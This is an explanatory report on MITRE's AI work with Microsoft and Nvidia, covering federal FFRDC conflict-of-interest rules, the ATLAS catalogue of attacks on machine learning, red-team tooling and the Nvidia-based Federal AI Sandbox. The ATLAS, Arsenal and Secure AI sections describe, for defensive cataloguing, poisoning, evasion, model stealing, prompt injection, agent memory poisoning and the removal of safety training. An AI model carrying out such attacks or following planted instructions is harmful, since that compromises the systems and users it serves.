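# MITRE's AI Partnerships with Microsoft, Nvidia and Other Companies

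## MITRE and the federal rules on its dealings with companies

The MITRE Corporation is an American nonprofit that does research and engineering for the US government. It was founded in 1958 and has headquarters in McLean, Virginia, and Bedford, Massachusetts. It mainly operates federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run and do long-term research for a government agency under special rules. In recent years MITRE has also worked on AI with Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies that sell to the government. MITRE has to stay independent as an adviser, so whether this work is appropriate depends partly on what the rules require.

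MITRE operated six of the 42 FFRDCs in December 2025, according to a MITRE fact sheet (2025). Each FFRDC has a sponsor, the agency that funds it and is responsible for its overall use.

| Center | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and Commerce as co-sponsors |
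| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology |

The National Security Engineering Center is the defense center, which matters because the Defense Department adds rules of its own to the general ones.

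The FFRDC model dates from just after the Second World War, when agencies wanted scientists and engineers whom they could not easily hire through the civil service, and advice from people who were not also selling them equipment. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, according to MITRE's primer *FFRDCs*. Some later became university research centers under a different arrangement, and others gave up FFRDC status to compete with industry.

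### What an FFRDC gets and what it owes

The main rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. An agency may set up an FFRDC for a special long-term need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. The center then gets access to government employees, installations and data "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship", and to suppliers' data, including sensitive and proprietary material. FFRDC staff may therefore see information that a company selling to the sponsoring agency would never show a competitor.

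In return, the center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. Section 35.017 does not require the center to tell the public, or the companies whose data it holds, about its other relationships.

These duties matter more because FFRDCs may help agencies choose contractors and judge their work. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets purchasing policy, confirmed in a letter that FFRDCs may do work "closely associated" with functions that only government employees may perform. According to MITRE's primer, the letter's examples include evaluating the technical side of bids, advising the board that picks a winner, and helping to assess a contractor's performance.

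### Three kinds of conflict

The FAR's general definition of an organizational conflict of interest applies here, because section 35.017 does not define the term. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, sets out that definition in *Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2022). A conflict exists when an organization's other activities or relationships leave it unable, "or potentially unable", to give the government impartial advice, when they impair, or might impair, its objectivity in doing the work, or when it has an unfair competitive advantage. The definition does not require proof that the advice was biased.

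Lawyers and courts sort these conflicts into three kinds. One of them, impaired objectivity, may arise when a contractor's outside business relationships give it a financial reason to slant its advice. For example, the Navy might hire a laboratory to report on whether a manufacturer's radar works when the laboratory earns a third of its income from that manufacturer.

Biased ground rules can occur when a contractor, as part of one job, helps set the terms of a later competition. For example, an engineering firm might write the specification for an agency's new payroll system so that only its own software fits, and then bid on the contract.

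A contractor has unequal access to information when it learns something nonpublic through its work that helps it win a later contract. For example, a consultancy that audits an agency's freight bills sees what every trucking company charges, and its own trucking business can use those prices to underbid them the next year.

Biased ground rules and unequal access cause harm mainly when the contractor later bids for work itself. FFRDCs can seldom do that, so impaired objectivity is the conflict of interest that affects them most directly. Tillipman notes that it is often very difficult to mitigate, particularly when it affects nearly every part of the contract.

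The standard also differs. For an ordinary contractor, the contracting officer must "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant potential conflicts before awarding the contract, for example by requiring a firewall between two teams or giving part of the work to a neutral third party. Section 35.017 does not offer these options and requires the FFRDC to be free from conflicts. Read literally, it sets a stricter standard than any other contractor faces. But the section gives no test for how close a relationship with a company can become before it counts as a conflict, and in practice the sponsor has to decide.

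### The ban on competing

According to MITRE's fact sheet, FFRDCs by law "can't manufacture products or compete directly with industry". The regulation's limits on both activities are narrower.

Every FFRDC has a written sponsoring agreement with its agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* (section 35.017-1, 2026) says that this agreement, or the agency's own policies, must bar the center from competing with any non-FFRDC organization when it responds to a federal agency's request for proposal, the formal invitation to bid for a contract. The exception is a request to operate an FFRDC, so MITRE may bid to run another center. The bar need not apply to the non-FFRDC operations of a parent organization or its other subsidiaries. An FFRDC may answer a federal agency's requests for information, qualifications or capabilities unless its sponsor restricts this.

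The ban covers bidding for federal work. It does not stop an FFRDC from giving away software that resembles a company's product or doing joint research with a company. Section 35.017 also says, more broadly, that the government does not intend FFRDCs to use their privileged information or access to compete with the private sector. It lets a center work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the work is not otherwise available from the private sector. Neither provision bans all competition with industry or forbids working with it. MITRE's fact sheet lists cooperative research agreements, technology licensing, open-source participation and contributions to industry standards among the benefits of FFRDCs.

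MITRE's position on manufacturing also has a basis in the FAR. Section 35.017-2 bars a center from quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it. This most likely means that a center may build a prototype but not a product line.

Other common descriptions of FFRDCs go beyond the FAR. MITRE's primer describes them as organizations that neither market nor manufacture what the government must acquire. Saying that they don't market is a fair account of how the centers behave, but it goes beyond the wording of the ban on bidding. The FAR also allows industrial firms to run FFRDCs, though the Defense Department requires nonprofit operators for its own centers. "By law" here means by regulation. The FAR's provisions on FFRDCs date from 1990 and, according to the primer, essentially codify a 1984 policy memorandum.

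### Trustees and reviews

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR (DFARS), bars the department from spending money on a defense FFRDC if one of the center's directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit company under contract to the department. The prohibition does not apply if the FFRDC has a conflict-of-interest policy for its board members that the department has approved.

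A MITRE trustee can also serve on a company's board if an approved policy is in place. The rule does not cover joint projects, purchases from a company, or employees who move between MITRE and a company. It applies to only one of MITRE's six centers, the National Security Engineering Center, although MITRE runs all six and its trustees serve the whole organization.

A sponsoring agreement can run for no more than five years. Before extending it, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review of whether it still needs the center, whether other sources could do the work, and how efficient and effective the center is, including its ability to maintain its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue the sponsorship. An agency that still needs the center but is unhappy with its operator can hold a competition for a new operator.

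The review gives the sponsor real power over MITRE, but it is a limited test of any single partnership. It covers a whole center over several years and considers objectivity among other criteria, such as quick response and cost. The sponsor also conducts the review itself, though it has come to rely on the center, and the FAR does not require it to publish its findings.

### The rules in force in December 2026

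The government is rewriting the entire FAR in what it calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, posted new model text for each part. According to the National Law Review, agencies then had 30 days to adopt it through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the official wording. Virtually all did, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

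The new text moves the FFRDC provisions from section 35.017 to subpart 35.4. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), in a copy posted by the Energy Department, still gives FFRDCs special access in return for objectivity, freedom from conflicts of interest and full disclosure. It also keeps the five-year limit, the comprehensive review and the limit on manufacturing, but changes some of the wording on companies.

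| Subject | Codified text (35.017 and 35.017-1) | Overhaul text (35.402 and 35.403) |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | No competing with non-FFRDCs in response to a federal "request for proposal" | No competing with non-FFRDCs "for Federal contracts" |
| Use of privileged access to compete with the private sector | "not the Government's intent" | FFRDCs "must not" do it |
| The parent organization's other work | Ban "is not required to be applied" | Ban "does not apply" |
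| Outside funders the agreement might allow | Examples include "nonprofit or profit organizations" | Examples include nonprofits but no longer businesses |

Overall, the new wording restricts the center slightly more and its parent slightly less. "Federal contracts" is arguably wider than "request for proposal", since agencies also buy in other ways. The change to the list of outside funders could affect company-funded work, but the list gives only examples, so a sponsor could probably still permit such work.

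Formal rulemaking is under way. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed rules in June 2026. A second batch followed on September 18, with comments due by October 19. It covers the FFRDC rules in Part 35 and the general rules on organizational conflicts in Part 9. At the start of December, Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) listed the two batches, an expected third and no final rules.

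Section 35.017 remains the codified regulation, but agencies that have adopted the deviations apply subpart 35.4 instead. An FFRDC contract signed before the change may still carry the older terms. Both versions impose the same duties on the points that matter most for MITRE's dealings with companies.

The definition of a conflict has not changed either, though Congress told the FAR Council to update it in a December 2022 law. *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), published in the Federal Register on January 15, sets out the proposed rule. Under its main terms, as reproduced by the law firm Schwabe, impaired objectivity would cover "financial or other interests" that might bias advice, which on a plain reading includes ties that involve no payment. One example is a contractor that helps an agency plan a purchase for which its own "affiliates or clients"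 may compete. Contracting officers would need hard facts, however, and could not disqualify anyone on innuendo. They could also accept the risk from impaired objectivity if the expected benefit outweighed it and they could manage the remaining risk.

The proposal is not in force. The council left it out when it rewrote Part 3, which covers improper business practices, and said it would address it in a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The government's regulatory agenda still listed the proposed rule in September 2025. In February 2026, the Defense Department asked contractors to suggest changes to its supplement, which contains the trustee rule, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul*. The trustee requirement comes from defense appropriations acts, so the department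 could not drop it by editing the supplement alone while Congress keeps it in law.

### The collaborations

These are the main projects to measure against the rules:

- October 2020: MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of methods for attacking machine-learning systems.
- March 2023: MITRE and Microsoft announced Arsenal, a plug-in for rehearsing attacks listed in ATLAS, the matrix's successor.
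- November 2023: MITRE and Microsoft announced additions to ATLAS on attacks against generative AI.
- May 2024: MITRE announced the Federal AI Sandbox, a computing facility for federal agencies built on an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a ready-made cluster of AI servers.
- March 2025: Nvidia named MITRE as one of its partners in research on AI-based 6G wireless networks.

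## Microsoft and the cataloguing of attacks on machine learning

MITRE and Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 because, in their view, many businesses were adopting machine learning without checking whether anyone could attack it. A machine-learning system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which gives it weaknesses that ordinary security tools don't check for. An attacker can add bad examples to the training data (poisoning), alter an input so that the model gives a wrong output (evasion), or query a model often enough to build a copy of it (model stealing). Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and defenses against them.

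Microsoft wrote at the launch that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had increased notably over four years, but gave no count. Its main evidence that companies were unprepared was its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* how Microsoft surveyed 28 organizations. At each one, they interviewed a developer who built models and a person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the organizations were in cybersecurity, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. None were startups, and most were in the United States or Europe. They acknowledge that the sample may not represent industry as a whole.

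The headline figure of 25 unprepared organizations is also slightly off, because it apparently includes three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. According to the detailed results, 22 organizations didn't secure their machine-learning systems and three did. Leaving out the government bodies barely changes the proportion (88 percent instead of 89), and a sample this small can't support a precise figure. The general finding is more believable, since only five of the 28 said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and a later study with 72 participants also found low awareness, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

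MITRE made more cautious claims about the danger than Microsoft did. Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, said in MITRE's announcement that the risks of AI are "often overstated" and that AI typically isn't the first route adversaries take, particularly against critical infrastructure.

Months before the launch, Siva Kumar and colleagues had also proposed a remedy, a curated repository of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of the framework MITRE already ran for ordinary cyberattacks. So the idea that MITRE host the catalogue appears in Microsoft's research, although neither organization said in its launch announcement who approached whom.

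### How the matrix works

The existing framework was ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers behave inside computer networks. It is a large table in which each column is a "tactic", something the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network or staying there unnoticed. The entries in a column are "techniques", the methods for achieving it. More than 80 percent of companies used ATT&CK in their security work, according to a 2020 survey cited in Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*.

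The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix used this layout so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a new one. Its reconnaissance column includes reading a company's research papers and press releases to find out which models it uses. Many entries, such as phishing for a password, come from ATT&CK, because attackers often combine conventional break-ins with attacks on the model. Others, such as poisoning the training data, apply only to machine learning.

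Case studies show how the entries fit together. In one of them, Microsoft staff attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. They were acting as a red team, a group that attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* gives the sequence, which runs through the matrix roughly as follows:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The team gathered information about the target model.
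2. **Initial access.** It used a valid account, a conventional technique, and found the model file and the training data.
3. **Evasion, offline.** With these files it could search methodically for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model err, without touching the live service.
4. **Evasion, online.** It sent the same examples to the live service through an exposed API, the interface that other programs use to reach it.
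5. **Impact.** The examples worked on the live model too and helped the team disrupt the service, which was its goal.

A defender can look for the easiest step to block, which here was probably the second. Tighter control over accounts and files requires no expertise in machine learning, and it would have forced the team to experiment on the live service, where someone might have noticed.

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* stated the limits of the first version. It was a "first cut attempt" that covered only known attacks, prescribed no definitive defenses, and didn't rank the risks. A bank could use it to learn that model stealing was possible, but not whether to worry about that more than phishing.

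The case studies also vary in how well outsiders can check them. Microsoft reported two exercises against its own products, and MITRE reported one against a commercial face-identification service, all without a public source. The case of Proofpoint, an email security company, is better documented. Two researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's filter wrote into email headers, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to work out which malicious emails would get through the real one. The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. A few of the cases are barely attacks on machine learning. In one, a researcher got into the files of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server. According to the page, this involved no adversarial machine-learning technique.

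### Who did what

The 11 other organizations were Bosch, IBM, Nvidia, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which is an FFRDC.

The project's front page, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, names 23 contributors from Microsoft, 21 from MITRE and 21 from the other 11 organizations combined, including four from Nvidia. It doesn't link anyone to particular entries, so it doesn't show what Nvidia's four contributors did. Microsoft and MITRE, which led the project, vetted the initial attacks as effective against working commercial systems. Microsoft also contributed the survey, several case studies and lessons from its own red team, such as that attackers usually steal a model to evade it later. The Toronto, Cardiff and Carnegie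 Mellon researchers gave input.

MITRE contributed its reputation and the ATT&CK format. Clancy said that organizations would share real incidents only if they had a "trustworthy, neutral party" to collect them, and that MITRE was one. Federal conflict-of-interest rules protect this same independence, and MITRE was offering it to a project that it led jointly with Microsoft, a large government supplier. Microsoft sells email security, for example, so it was helping to vet a case about a failure by Proofpoint, a competitor. But the Proofpoint flaw was already public, and Microsoft's own failures are prominent among the cases, including Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 24 hours of its launch in 2016 after Twitter users taught it to post abuse. The launch announcements don't mention any payment between MITRE and Microsoft.

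### From the matrix to ATLAS

MITRE, Microsoft and a larger group that included McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Citadel AI produced version 2.0 of the matrix in spring 2021 and renamed it ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* quotes Christina Liaghati of MITRE, who told Eidson that the maturing matrix "needed a stronger name to foster even more community adoption". The new version was an interactive website that linked each case study to the techniques used in it.

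ATLAS has more than tripled since then. The table uses counts from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and EC-Council, a security training and certification body. EC-Council's count of techniques most likely includes sub-techniques, which are narrower variants of a technique, so the table combines techniques and sub-techniques for the earlier dates.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
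|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 | 57 |

MITRE had switched to monthly releases of ATLAS by spring 2026 and now numbers them by date. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) links 14 of its 16 tactics to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, which are specific to AI, are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy.

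MITRE also began labelling each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The labels partly fix an early weakness of the matrix, because a security team can now separate what criminals do from what academics have shown to be possible, though the labels still don't indicate how often an attack happens.

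Much of the recent growth concerns generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running software. MITRE and Microsoft worked together on the generative AI additions of November 2023. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has been the most visible contributor of agent material. It worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques, released in autumn 2025. One is poisoning an agent's memory, so that a planted instruction affects what the agent does in later conversations. Another is getting an agent to leak data through its own tools, such as by emailing a file to the attacker. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026, which added a technique involving the interfaces that agents use to reach AI services.

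Other companies have submitted single cases. Trend Micro, a security vendor, submitted one in 2025 about the poisoning of an AI model stored in the cloud. The company had found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online repositories of packaged software, and 70 percent of them let outsiders change the contents.

In February 2026, MITRE published its own investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for the techniques that attackers depended on most, since blocking those would do the most good.

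Zenity and Trend Micro both sell protection against the kinds of attack they documented. That gives them expertise, but also a reason to want those attacks in a well-known catalogue. When Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its case, it noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Open publication may or may not be enough to answer the worry about favoring vendors, which concerns MITRE's independence more than ATLAS.

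There is some evidence that people outside the project use ATLAS. The software company ThreatConnect built version 4.9.1 into its threat-analysis products, according to its *CAL Doc Analysis Service Improvements*. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary for planning defenses but rates it only "Assess", which means it is worth exploring but is not a recommendation to adopt it.

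### Arsenal

A security team that has read the catalogue still has to find out whether the attacks would work on its own systems, and few security staff know how to attack a machine-learning model. MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal with Microsoft in March of that year as a way for them to do it without a deep background in AI. Arsenal is a plug-in that connects three existing things:

- **ATLAS** supplies the techniques, and so the plan of what an attacker would do.
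- **Counterfit**, an open-source tool from Microsoft, supplies the attacks on the model itself.
- **Caldera**, MITRE's open-source platform for imitating an attacker on one's own network, supplies the automation. The user chooses an "adversary profile", which is a set of techniques, and Caldera carries them out on the test machines.

Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one AI model. Microsoft turned them into a general tool and released it in 2021. Most of its attacks are published algorithms from other open-source libraries, which users can run through a single set of commands. It can attack models that work on text, images or tables, wherever they run.

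In a rehearsed attack on an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, Caldera first searches a test machine for the files of a saved model or for a service running one. It then gains access to the model and prepares a picture for it to classify. Counterfit repeatedly makes small changes to the picture and checks the model's answer until the model gets the picture wrong. Afterwards the security team can see which steps its monitoring detected. MITRE's *Arsenal* includes a ready-made profile for the opening steps, called Tensormancer, which looks for models built with Google's TensorFlow software.

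The rehearsal includes the break-in, which is an advantage over using Counterfit alone. Clancy said other automated tools were better suited to studying flaws within a model than the threats it would face as part of a company's network. This fits the Azure case, where the team obtained the model through an ordinary account.

The 2023 announcement said that Arsenal had a limited number of adversary profiles and that Microsoft and MITRE planned to keep adding to it. They don't seem to have added much. In November 2025 Arsenal's public page still listed only abilities and profiles from June 2023, and it called for a 2018 or 2020 version of the Ubuntu operating system. In May 2024 MITRE listed Arsenal on Caldera's page among plug-ins that are ready to use but that the Caldera team neither includes by default nor maintains. The ATLAS team could still have been maintaining it, so the listing alone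 doesn't show that MITRE had dropped it.

Counterfit looks just as inactive. Its last code change was on October 4, 2023, according to a March 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. Microsoft hadn't formally archived it by then, but in April 2026 Microsoft's *Counterfit* page still listed the version as 1.1.0. The attacks on that page mostly alter images, short texts and tables. They don't include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a chatbot reads, although this is now a central threat in ATLAS. The tools for rehearsing the attacks in ATLAS mostly haven't kept up with its coverage of chatbots and agents.

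Microsoft said in 2021 that its red team routinely used Counterfit. By March 2025, 842 GitHub users had starred the project, which shows interest but not necessarily use. There is even less evidence that Arsenal is used. MITRE published a photograph of two of its staff testing the plug-in in its laboratory, but clear signs of use elsewhere are hard to find.

### Secure AI and the sharing of incidents

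The joint work has since moved to a larger group. In June 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose member companies do security research together, started a project called Secure AI to extend ATLAS. MITRE (2024) described the Center as privately funded and run by MITRE Engenuity, a MITRE foundation. The project is therefore most likely outside the FFRDCs, which have stricter rules on competing with companies.

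Microsoft was one of 16 participants in the first phase. The others included banks (Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered), security companies (AttackIQ, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, among others), Intel, Verizon, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The second phase, which ended with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS, also had 16 participants. Ten, including Microsoft, had stayed on from the first, and the newcomers included Fortinet, Siemens and Lloyds Banking Group. Nvidia did not take part in either phase.

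Contributions are better documented here than for the original matrix. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, credit Booz Allen with gathering material on how attackers work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Standard Chartered helped identify the threat that an attacker can strip the safety training out of a model that anyone can download and modify. Intel pressed for detailed logs of who uses a model. HiddenLayer's researchers had hidden ransomware inside a widely used image-recognition model.

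*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the second phase produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 defenses and more than 20 case studies. The phase also supported a searchable map of how the entries in ATLAS relate to each other. MITRE planned to use the map for an AI agent that answers questions about ATLAS, and had made that agent public by August 2026.

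Secure AI has also returned to the problem that Arsenal was meant to solve. Its members wrote guidance and code for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. In May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera through "new emulation plugins". Cunningham and Dotter don't mention Arsenal or Counterfit, so this looks more like a replacement than a revival. If the plan goes ahead, a group of 16 companies will have taken over work that Microsoft and MITRE began together.

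In autumn 2024, MITRE launched the other main product of Secure AI, a system for sharing reports of AI incidents. Anyone can report an attack or accident through a public website. MITRE then considers the person's organization for membership in a trusted group, whose members receive anonymized data on incidents at other organizations. The reports use STIX, a standard format for security information, so that members' existing software can read them. MITRE compares the system to one it runs for aviation, which collects safety data to help prevent accidents.

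A company might report an incident this way even if it would never agree to a public case study. Such incidents can be expensive. MITRE (2023) cites one ATLAS case in which attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million. How well the sharing works depends on how many organizations take part. Neither the launch announcement nor the May 2026 account of Secure AI gives the number of incidents reported.

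Unlike the rest of this work, incident sharing is restricted, which matters for MITRE's independence. Anyone can read ATLAS and download Counterfit or Arsenal, so Microsoft gets nothing from them that its competitors can't also get. Only organizations that MITRE admits receive the incident data, and MITRE sees reports about companies whose products its federal sponsors may be buying.

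## Nvidia's supercomputer and the projects that use its products

Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training AI, had a small role in the 2020 threat matrix. Its dealings with MITRE grew in May 2024, when MITRE announced that it would build the Federal AI Sandbox around an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a cluster of servers with the networking and software to work as one machine. MITRE has also used Nvidia's products in projects on self-driving vehicles and 6G wireless networks.

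### The purchase

MITRE bought the Sandbox's supercomputer. Its announcement of the Sandbox (MITRE, 2024) quotes Anthony Robbins, Nvidia's vice president for the public sector, on "MITRE's purchase of a DGX SuperPOD", and an Nvidia case study, *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good*, lists MITRE as the customer. MITRE usually describes the Sandbox as built "in partnership with NVIDIA". There is some basis for this, since Nvidia's staff help to run training and workshops, and its weather researchers worked with MITRE on a large data set. But nothing public suggests that Nvidia shared the cost.

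MITRE paid for the supercomputer from its own research and development budget, according to its summary of a Boston Globe article. No agency bought it, but taxpayers probably paid for it indirectly because MITRE works mainly for the government.

In May 2024, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, put the supercomputer's price at about $20 million for a planned 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Defense Think Tank MITRE To Build AI Supercomputer With Nvidia* (2024). The finished machine has 248 GPUs. Nvidia puts eight in each server, so MITRE has 31 servers instead of 32, most likely because Nvidia's standard design leaves one out to make room for network-management connections.

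The $20 million total works out to about $81,000 for each of the 248 GPUs, but that includes the ordinary processors, memory and fast network links each server needs. It may also include storage, software licenses, installation and support. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2024) calls the machine a "$20 million supercomputer" and says the Sandbox comes with licenses for Nvidia's full AI software suite, but it doesn't break down the cost, so the figure can't show whether MITRE paid full price.

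Neither MITRE nor Nvidia has disclosed any discount, donated equipment or free services, but there could have been some, because the terms of the contract are not public. Any free help was most likely the training or the weather researchers' time, and neither organization has said who paid for them.

### What agencies get

MITRE argued that agencies wanted to try AI but lacked the computers for it. Clancy told Nextgov/FCW in *NVIDIA and MITRE team up on an AI sandbox* (2024) that there were "lots of GPUs scattered across the federal government" but few places where agencies could use many of them together. He said in IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox* (2024) that the alternative to sharing was for every agency to buy its own supercomputer and spend a couple of years learning to use it.

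The machine went into service in late 2024 in Ashburn, Virginia. MITRE had tried to install it at its Massachusetts headquarters but couldn't get enough electricity there. It named the computer Judy, after Judy Clapp, a software engineer who worked at MITRE for 46 years. A fact sheet from MITRE (2026), dated March 19, gives its current state:

- **Processors:** 248 Nvidia H100 GPUs.
- **Storage:** 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) from VAST Data, a storage company.
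- **Security:** approval to hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must protect, such as some personal or law-enforcement records.
- **Users:** all of MITRE's federal sponsors.
- **Support:** Nvidia's AI software, and periodic training and workshops.

Nvidia's case study also refers to security for classified information, but MITRE's fact sheet claims approval only for the controlled unclassified kind.

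An agency gets access through its existing contract with one of MITRE's six FFRDCs, so it probably doesn't need a separate purchase. It can submit a job, such as training a small model on its own data, and MITRE's engineers help prepare the data. On larger projects, MITRE may take the lead. The Sandbox also includes smaller GPU clusters for testing and a collection of open-source models that users can run without training anything.

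Clancy expected agencies to leave the Sandbox knowing "exactly what they want to go buy" and how large a system they need. This could save an agency from an expensive mistake, but it also means agencies base their plans on one supplier's equipment.

Companies can use the machine too. In an April 2026 newsletter, MITRE (2026) described the Sandbox as a place where "government and industry" can use high-powered computing. MITRE's fact sheets don't give the number of agencies or companies that have used it, or how busy it is.

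### The exaflop claim

MITRE advertises "an exaFLOP of 8-bit AI compute", or a billion billion calculations per second. The claim is roughly right, but only under favorable assumptions.

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so a chip can process it much faster than the 64-bit numbers used in most scientific computing. AI models can use this lower precision for much of their arithmetic.

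The other assumption is sparsity. Many of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be set to zero with little harm. If at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero, an H100 can skip them and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped calculations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised speed. Most training runs don't use this shortcut because the weights have to fit that pattern.

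Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, and half that without it. For the whole machine, this gives:

| GPUs | With sparsity | Without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 248 (as built) | 0.98 exaflops | 0.49 exaflops |
| 256 (as planned) | 1.01 exaflops | 0.51 exaflops |

The advertised exaflop is the theoretical peak with sparsity, and the peak for ordinary training is about half an exaflop. Real jobs run slower still, because the chips spend time waiting for data.

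The Sandbox is well suited to training small specialized models and adapting existing ones, but it could not produce a rival to the leading commercial models. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (each adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. At 40 percent of its half-exaflop peak, the machine could train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about three days. It would need about a year to match the training of Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

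The supercomputer was small even when MITRE ordered it. The Post compared the machine's planned 256 GPUs with the 37,888 in Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and the 350,000 in a system Meta was planning. A Stanford group that studies language models had 68 GPUs.

The government's largest supercomputers are much faster than MITRE's in 2026. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ranked second in the world in June with 1.809 exaflops, according to *From Pilots to Production* (2026). The ranking measures speed on 64-bit numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, MITRE's 248 GPUs would reach at most about 0.017 exaflops at that precision, so El Capitan is more than 100 times as fast. MITRE's figure of one exaflop is for lower-precision calculations and can't be compared directly with El Capitan's.

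El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear-weapons work, and a benefits agency can't simply book time on it. Such an agency is more likely to compare the Sandbox with renting GPUs from a cloud company, which may offer newer ones, since Nvidia has released faster chips since the H100. The Sandbox's advantages are the engineers who come with it and the existing contract, which matter more as the hardware ages.

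### Weather, cybersecurity and benefits

In October 2024, MITRE (2024) announced plans to use the machine to train three foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The models were for weather forecasting, cybersecurity and government benefits, and the weather project has produced by far the most results.

The original aim was to improve forecasts over water. Clancy said that forecasters had good models for land but were "for the most part" throwing away satellite data about the oceans, according to MeriTalk. MITRE wanted ocean forecasts as local as a ZIP code, for uses such as cargo shipping and storm warnings. Nvidia's case study describes work with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) toward 1-kilometer-resolution forecasts over water, but doesn't report their accuracy.

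The main published product is Weather 1K, a data set of estimated past weather across the continental United States at points 1 kilometer apart, every 10 minutes, from sea level to 62,000 feet. It includes wind, temperature, pressure and radar reflectivity, which indicates rain and snow. AI forecasting models learn from past weather, so they have trouble predicting local detail that their training data lacks.

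MITRE and Nvidia's Earth-2 team, which develops weather software, made Weather 1K using AceCast, a weather simulator from the company TempoQuest. The work took 345,000 hours of GPU time, according to Trifiletti in *Advancing AI-Based Forecasts for Wildfire Management*. That equals running all 248 GPUs for 58 days. Weather 1K is about 7 petabytes, which would fill more than three quarters of the Sandbox's storage.

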